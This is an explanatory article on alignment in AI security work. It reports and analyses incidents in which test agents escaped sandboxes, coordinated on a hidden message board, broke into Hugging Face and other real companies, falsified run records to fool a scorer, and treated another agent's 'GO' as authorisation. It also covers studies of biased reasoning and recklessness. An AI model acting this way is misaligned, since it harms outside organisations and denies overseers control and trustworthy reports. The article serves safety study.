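# Alignment of AI models used to attack and defend computer systems

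## What does alignment mean for an AI model that does security work?

Computer security is the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems and finding out what they did if they got in. AI models now search software for weaknesses, break into systems, watch networks for signs of intrusion and help reconstruct break-ins. Such a model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended, which includes keeping to the limits people have given it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models the company was testing escaped their isolation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether those models were misaligned depends largely on how the word is defined.

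### Attackers, testers and responders

An attacker enters a system without its owner's permission, to steal, spy, extort or destroy. An authorised tester uses many of the same methods with permission, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses the tester finds. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), in their testing guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list finding vulnerabilities and checking compliance with a policy among the purposes of such work. The difference between a tester and an attacker is largely a written agreement. Before a test starts, the tester and the owner agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying it out. These rules set the scope, which is the systems the tester may touch and the methods the tester may use.

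An incident responder investigates and contains break-ins. NIST divides the work into detecting an incident, responding to it and recovering from it. Responders read the attacker's malicious code, trace the route in and work out what the attacker could have reached next, so they have to know roughly what the attacker knows.

Knowledge that serves both harmful and legitimate ends is usually called dual use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how a "persistence mechanism" works, meaning the way planted software survives a restart. A responder who wants to remove one and an attacker who wants to build one can ask in identical words. A developer therefore cannot easily train a model to lack the attacker's knowledge while keeping the defender's. The model also cannot tell from the request alone whether the work is legitimate, because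 the facts that make it so (a signed contract, ownership of the server, a job in the security team) lie outside the text, and anyone can claim them falsely.

### What settles how a model acts

Several layers bear on what a model does with a request like that, and it is worth keeping them apart.

Capability is what the model can do when it tries, such as finding the flaw in a program. In security work this mostly means the capability of an AI agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps with little or no human direction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the loop in which an agent works. The model writes a message to a tool, such as a command for a computer to run. A program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model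 writes a message that ends its turn. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer.

Trained dispositions are what the model tends to do with its capability. Developers shape some of them through safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and to avoid harm while it works. Training can also instil tendencies that nobody chose. The best-known example is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score in a way that the task's designer did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

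A refusal occurs when a model declines a request or its provider blocks it. Refusals are only one part of safety training, though they are the part users notice. An agent that has accepted a task may work for hours, and other dispositions, such as checking whose machine it has reached or giving up when the task turns out to be impossible, keep it within bounds late in the job. Developers can reduce refusals without deliberately changing these other dispositions. They use the resulting reduced-refusal models for testing or offer them to vetted users. A programme that gives vetted security workers such a model is called trusted access.

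Asking a model what it thinks of an action is a poor way to learn whether it would take that action. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how several models behaved in simulated attack scenarios at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Most of the models frequently continued attacks that they said, when asked separately, would harm real people.

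Safeguards are protections placed around a model rather than trained into it. A cyber classifier is a separate filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous hacking activity and can block them. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything. Automatic review can stop an agent's action before it takes effect. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a program or agent away from other systems.

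Who controls a model's rules, classifiers and dispositions depends on how people get the model. People can use a hosted model only through its provider's service, where the provider's rules apply and the provider runs the classifiers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, then run and alter the model on their own machines. The files don't include the provider's classifiers, and a user with the skill to retrain the model can also change its dispositions.

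No developer relies on a single layer of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts from the premise that every alignment technique fails under some conditions. This is the argument for defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose two layers each miss one dangerous action in a hundred. If the misses are independent, one dangerous action in ten thousand gets past both, but if the same cause defeats both layers, one in a hundred still gets through.

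### What a capability test switches off

Developers and outside evaluators run capability tests to learn how dangerous a model could be. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking challenge in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Evaluators often set it inside a cyber range, a network that mimics real systems.

Evaluators usually switch the cyber classifiers off for such tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes running without cyber safeguards as standard in cybersecurity evaluations, and AISI's *Incident Report* treats it as common practice. If a model fails to capture the flag with its classifier on, the failure could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the classifier stopped it. Evaluators want to measure the model's full ability because an attacker who got around the classifier would have access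 to all of it. A developer may supply a reduced-refusal model for the same reason. OpenAI also uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model will need on release, which requires seeing what the model does with fewer of them.

In its July 2026 tests, AISI separately chose to give the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It now requires a positive reason for granting that access.

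A typical test leaves in place the model's capability, its other trained dispositions, and whatever isolation and monitoring the evaluator has built. The model's dispositions therefore matter more than usual, in a setting where the model is instructed to attack something. The public uses these models in different settings, so a test result does not translate directly into a rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use.

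AISI and Anthropic differ somewhat in which safeguard they emphasize. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic agrees that infrastructure should be secure but adds that its models should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. These positions are compatible, since an open network connection explains how a model could reach a stranger's server but not why the model attacked it.

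### Intent, authority and harm

AISI defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". OpenAI's definition, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, adds responsiveness to human oversight. Neither definition specifies whose intention counts when the people involved want different things, as they regularly do in security work. In those cases, "aligned" can refer to three different standards.

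In the most familiar sense, a model is aligned if it does what the person running it (the operator) wants, as that person would explain it if asked. A second sense requires the model to stay within what the operator has a right to do. A third concerns harm to people outside the arrangement, which a model might be expected to avoid whatever its operator wants or has permission for.

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* distinguishes three risks. A model has misaligned goals when it pursues the wrong objective, for example by deleting all the files when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. The second risk is harmful instructions, where the model does what the user says but the instruction itself is harmful. The third is execution errors, where the model understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. The October 2026 revision, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable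 and beneficial AI*, treats faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation as separate values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation covers both firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of what a model does.

Authority over a computer is harder to find in these rules. OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks instructions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally defaults that context can override. Text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. This ranking determines whose instructions prevail in a conversation, but it doesn't establish that the user owns the server. The fixed rules also require models to avoid breaking laws, which covers flagrant cases,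 but a model can apply that rule only if it can tell whose machine it is working on.

An agent can meet one of the standards while failing another. Suppose an online shop hires a tester, and the rules of engagement list twelve servers. The tester sets an agent to find out whether an outsider could get at the customer records. On one of the twelve, the agent finds a password for a thirteenth server, which holds the records but belongs to a delivery company and is not on the list. If the agent logs in and copies the records, it follows the brief literally but exceeds the tester's authority, since the shop cannot give permission for a machine it does not own. Whether it also does harm depends on details, such as whether it copies other shops' data or locks the delivery company's staff out of their accounts.

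Now suppose the agent stays on the twelve servers and never mentions the thirteenth. It has kept within its authority and damaged nothing, but it has still failed the tester, who would have wanted that password near the top of the report. The agent would do better to leave the thirteenth server alone, report the password and ask how to proceed. Staying on the list doesn't guarantee safety either, because a check that is within scope can still crash the shop's payment server on a busy Saturday, which harms customers as well as the shop.

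Many briefs are vaguer than this one and don't list what is in scope, so the model has to infer it. OpenAI expects its agents to fill in such missing details while carefully controlling their side effects in the real world. A model can skip this inference by treating whatever it can reach as permitted, and Anthropic found one of its models reasoning along these lines during a test. Evaluators call an action based on such reasoning "unsanctioned". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses the term to mean only that the action went beyond the intended scope, whether or not the model misread its operator or anyone was harmed.

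### Whose intentions count

A defender's own autonomous agent should follow the intentions of the organisation that runs it, within the limits of that organisation's authority. All three standards require roughly the same behaviour here, and failures are mostly failures of reliability. The agent might shut down a healthy system, or chase an intruder onto somebody else's network. It might also obey the wrong person. Attackers write some of the emails, files and log entries that a defensive agent reads, and they can use prompt injection, which means placing text there that the model will take as an instruction. Doing too little is also a failure. Campbell and colleagues worry about an agent that meets a refusal partway through a job, leaves the system exposed and reports the task complete, though their study covered people typing single requests and did not measure this.

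The attacker's model is a stranger case. Once someone has stripped out the safety training, the model may follow its operator's intent very well, and by that standard alone one would have to call it aligned. The intentions that ought to count belong to people who never speak to it, above all the owners of the systems under attack. Failure from their side is the tool working as its operator wishes. An attacker running an altered open-weight model on private machines has also left the provider's classifiers behind, so whatever protection remains has to come from outside: from the target's own defences, or from earlier decisions about which models to release. (The attacker can suffer alignment failures too, when the model misunderstands the job or does damage that the attacker did not want. That is little comfort to the victim.)

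When a responder asks a safety-trained model to investigate an attack, the model should take into account the responder's intentions and the authority of the organisation that suffered the break-in. If the model is hosted, the provider's rules also apply, but the provider usually cannot check who is asking. The characteristic failure is a refusal, in which the model or its classifier mistakes the attacker's code for an attacker's request and blocks legitimate forensic work. Campbell and colleagues documented this pattern in models from 2024. Refusing is not automatically the cautious choice, because it can harm the people whose data the intruder is still copying. A model that believes everyone who claims to be a responder makes the opposite error and can end up helping an attacker.

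A model in a capability test does not exactly fit any of these cases. Its operators ask it to attack, much as a criminal would, but they intend an exercise against a target they have permission to use. Alignment here depends on what the operators intend, and a model goes against that intention if it extends the attack to a system whose owner never agreed to take part.

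## How did OpenAI's models come to break into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. OpenAI had asked them to attack practice targets on its own machines, but between July 11 and July 13, 2026, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Similar behaviour had been growing inside OpenAI's research systems for about two months, and staff had seen parts of it at least three times before the attack.

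### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built on existing software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must turn that flaw into a working attack, or exploit. It proves success by retrieving a flag from the target. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in May, reported that with standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within two hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, the two best results.

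Some of the tasks have no solution. A flaw does not always give an attacker enough control to reach the flag, and the people who build a benchmark like this cannot always tell in advance whether it does. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the developers estimate 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI allowed the three to study how its agents had behaved.

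About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale the same month. As is usual in tests of a model's full ability, OpenAI had reduced both models' refusals and left out the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review that its products use.

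The remaining safeguard was isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them reach Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, which made it a possible route out of the sandbox. Many agents also shared a single login to it, so one agent could come across traces of another there.

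### Two months of warnings

The earliest episodes that OpenAI describes in detail in its technical report on the incident come from training runs. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After working at it for a long time, the agent tried to break into Artifactory to get the files. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, and they gradually came to use Artifactory as a message board.

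By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the board and that some agents had internet access they should not have had. Also on May 26, agents in unrelated research found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed, and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack, though the two look similar in hindsight.

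On June 26, during an ExploitGym run, agents exploited another flaw to gain administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

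It continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity knocked Artifactory offline late on July 4. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a full takeover. They took the service down, blocked the flaw, removed the shared login from new work and told JFrog about the vulnerability. OpenAI says the leaders handling this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although others in the company had seen it in late May and again on June 27. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

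Rebuilding Artifactory removed the agents' messages, but it didn't undo the research model's training. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open.

### The attack

OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Shortly after midnight (UTC) on July 8, agents reached the internet again through Artifactory. That evening, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. More than 50 agents joined this new message board within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files.

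The agents had almost immediately found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. In OpenAI's version of the test, submitting that flag would have earned full marks. However, the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also inspect the record of each run to see whether they had obtained the flag through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI had built no such check, so much of what the agents did next was an attempt to get past something that did not exist. OpenAI notes that this did not improve their score.

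On July 9 agents gained a more convenient base on the internet by taking over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal says its own platform was unaffected. The next morning an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site, and posted them on the board.

The break-in began early on Saturday, July 11, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose secrets, including credentials for its production systems, which serve real users. Hundreds of agents then switched from other projects to the break-in. By the afternoon, an agent was running its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level control across several clusters of machines.

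In total they ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging service. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, but agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs but could not identify it. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

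### Two companies, one incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring and made it public on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from end to end, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not know which model was responsible, and it supposed that the attacker had either jailbroken a hosted model, meaning tricked it past its safety training, or used an open-weight model without restrictions. (Hosted models had also blocked much of the company's own attempt to analyse the attack.)

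The supposition was reasonable but wrong, since it assumed a human attacker who had chosen the target.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Its agents were still active on OpenAI's own network. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert at midday, and staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

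OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face also confirmed that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

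OpenAI announced its role on July 21. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the episode "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate for the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face's staff had stopped the attack on their company a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The staff did not know whose agents they were stopping.

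A week later OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) counted eight Artifactory vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in JFrog's notes for the corrected version.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI gave its first explanation in a July statement. It said the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to take solutions from Hugging Face's database.

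Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive in the transcripts. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so a genuine solution was of little use to them. They wanted information about the scorer so they could make a cheated answer pass as a legitimate one, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier runs. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. An AI model assigned these labels and the researchers did not have time to inspect them in detail, so the exact split deserves little weight. By August, OpenAI had come to partly agree. It still considered the search for solutions a primary driver, but added that reasoning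 about the scorer had kept many agents attacking Hugging Face long after they had the flag.

Individual scores do not explain everything the agents did. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run to provide information that only others could use. It concluded "Sacrifice rational" after other agents pressed it to go ahead.

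Judging by their published chains of thought, at least some of the agents knew the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) had suggested in late July, a month before the chains of thought were published, that the models may not have known they were hacking or cheating, which is now hard to maintain.

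Such recognition occasionally changed what an agent did. A few agents declined to take part. When one proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. Forlini also quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

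### Whom the agents tried to deceive

The agents expected a scorer to read their records, so they worked hard to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found false records of what a command did in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. Many agents tried to rewrite the earlier part of their transcripts, but the researchers found none that succeeded.

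The agents nearly always aimed this deception at the automatic scorer. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually when a check blocked their next step. They rarely tried to mislead people. In one of the clearest attempts, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as routine diagnostics.

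None of this means the agents were open with humans. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, but none looked for a way.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. These transcripts cover the agents that used the board well, but they provide almost no evidence about the tens of thousands that did not, because OpenAI selected transcripts that mentioned the board or showed signs of the intrusion. The findings therefore show what agents did once they had found other agents, but not how likely an agent was to misbehave in the first place.

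The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models. The transcripts were too long for them to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that its account of the malicious change to the Hugging Face repository did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. They saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed. This matters most for the finding that deception of humans was rare, because a reader sympathetic to the agent would miss such deception.

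The researchers' agreement with OpenAI also limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material dates from July 7 or later. This excluded the May warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement also did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers state that, except where they note it, these removals left out nothing important to their conclusions.

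### Why it happened, according to OpenAI

OpenAI first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later as a case of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its page with updates from July to September 2026. Whether misalignment or missing safeguards is more to blame is disputed, and OpenAI's later tests suggest that its usual safeguards would have caught much of the activity. OpenAI's account of where the behaviour came from has four parts.

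The most familiar explanation is reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader misses a cheat, training strengthens the cheat just as it would an honest solution. OpenAI found cases of this in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw in the set-up, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It found that it had far more control over the machine than OpenAI intended, and used that control to change the time.

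The second example is closer to what happened in July, because the agent's task did not work as described. OpenAI says that such faults are hard to eliminate from training at this scale. Each time an agent is rewarded for getting around a fault by breaking into something, it learns to treat bypassing security as part of the task. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from training and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of systems outside the task had also increased in one of them.

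The research model's persistence made this worse. It rarely gave up, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

(The 22% is lower than the developers' estimate that 30 to 40% of targets are impossible. Both figures could be right if OpenAI counted any correct flag as an answer, including flags that agents obtained by an unintended route.)

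The agents' habit of communicating also seems to come from training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised a channel, often after one agent came across a note that another had left for itself. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

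Finally, agents took on goals from one another. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that its instructions covered only the practice target, not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no human had approved it and the second agent had no authority to do so. OpenAI says it is now building training environments that teach models to distrust instructions like this.

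These four explanations are compatible, but some have stronger evidence than others. The figures on unsolved tasks are the most persuasive because they compare tasks within the same test. Even so, they don't show whether the agents strayed from their tasks because the tasks were impossible or because hard tasks kept them running long enough to find the board. The claims about training rest on trends that OpenAI found in its own records, using monitors it had improved in hindsight to look for this behaviour, and nobody outside the company has checked them. OpenAI writes only that rewarded cheating "may have contributed". A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the faulty tasks and the rewarded cheats, put it in the same sandbox, and see whether it still looks for a way out. OpenAI's published accounts of the incident don't include this experiment.

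## Why did models in other cyber tests attack real people and companies?

In several other cyber tests, models attacked real people and companies while trying to finish an exercise. Mistakes in the tests made these attacks possible by giving the models a route to the real internet or leaving them without a workable solution. The investigations suggest that the models attacked because they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and to keep going even when the result could hurt somebody.

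Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. AISI reported one of its own in August. Järviniemi and colleagues also list incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents across seven test runs. All seven were capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's public products, and in each run a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours.

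Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution within the simulation, but the model reached the real PyPI. It spent most of the session trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely scan new software. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when its session timed out.

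Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions against the intended target, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the company's user records, deleted an account, and stopped when the company's system no longer responded. The same company was attacked in four runs of this test.

The third case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The model tested at length whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets, broke into one and copied files from it. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

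The fourth case happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it. The command to end the task failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it got into an outsider's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information.

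| Model | Did it consider the target real? | Did it consider the target part of the exercise? | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No, according to its reasoning | Yes | The session timed out |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes, without checking | The target stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Only at the end | Yes, until it recognised a company's name | The model stopped |
| Early Opus 4.6 | It rarely considered the question | Yes | The budget ran out |

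Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It said its models had attacked real systems because they appeared to believe those systems were part of a simulation. News coverage repeated this explanation. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as uploading its package "believing it was part of a simulation".

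The explanation was based mostly on the chains of thought, in which Mythos 5 regularly said its environment was simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had been too confident in inferring the models' beliefs from their statements.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so during the task.

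Mythos 5's answers also changed as the attack went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package more than a thousand actions later, although nothing it had seen since then justified greater confidence. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13%).

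When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic challenged this estimate, the model called it "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

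Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. It had seen milder forms before. In a simulated business, for instance, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to take part in it. The second problem is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The two can occur separately. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company with real users rather than a simulation, but it assumed it had permission. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, the model answered yes 75% of the time, but when then asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had.

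It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 actually believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 19% of the actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. The tools sometimes produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

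### Restarting the model with different evidence

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by looking at what a model does when the evidence changes, regardless of what it says it believes. Anthropic does this with a method called resampling.

1. The researchers pick a point in the transcript, such as the moment just before Mythos 5 commits to uploading its package.
2. They edit what the model has in front of it. They might add a detail that only a real website would have, or one that suggests a simulation. They also keep an unedited version for comparison.
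3. They run the model from that point many times. Another Claude model makes up the results of its commands, so nothing reaches a real system.
4. An AI grader counts how often the model still takes the harmful action.

Mythos 5 did not attack less often when it had stronger evidence that the target was real, although it should have if it was attacking because it thought the target was fake. When it was about to commit to its plan, it said that the target might be real in about 11% of runs with weaker signs of a real internet and 88% of runs with stronger signs. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, however strong the signs were. In one run, it said that it was probably looking at the real PyPI or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

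Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan when the output stated outright that the machine was on the public internet and not a replica, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope also helped, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity builds a kind of momentum, which an instruction can interrupt only briefly.

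The other two models responded to different things. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of unedited runs. A record showing that the company had been in business for years made almost no difference, as expected for a model that already knew the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading of data. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have acted because it didn't consider whether it had permission, a question it hardly ever raised unprompted, rather than because it lacked information about the target.

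The internal research model had stopped on its own, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always did when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

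An explicit option to stop also changed this model's behavior. Anthropic added an instruction saying that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When restarted from just after its target disappeared, the model now gave up within four turns in every run. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task, but the command for doing so was broken.

A weakness of resampling is that each run starts from everything the model had already done, so part of the misbehaviour may come from the model continuing a transcript in which it is already misbehaving. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between edited and unedited runs more than the absolute rates, partly because the AI graders could be badly calibrated.

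Anthropic built new exercises on a simulated internet to see what models do from a fresh start. The exercises could not be solved within the stated scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Another AI model ran the exercises and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

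In every run where a model did severe harm, it treated some part of the situation as fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, which compared two cyber ranges with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

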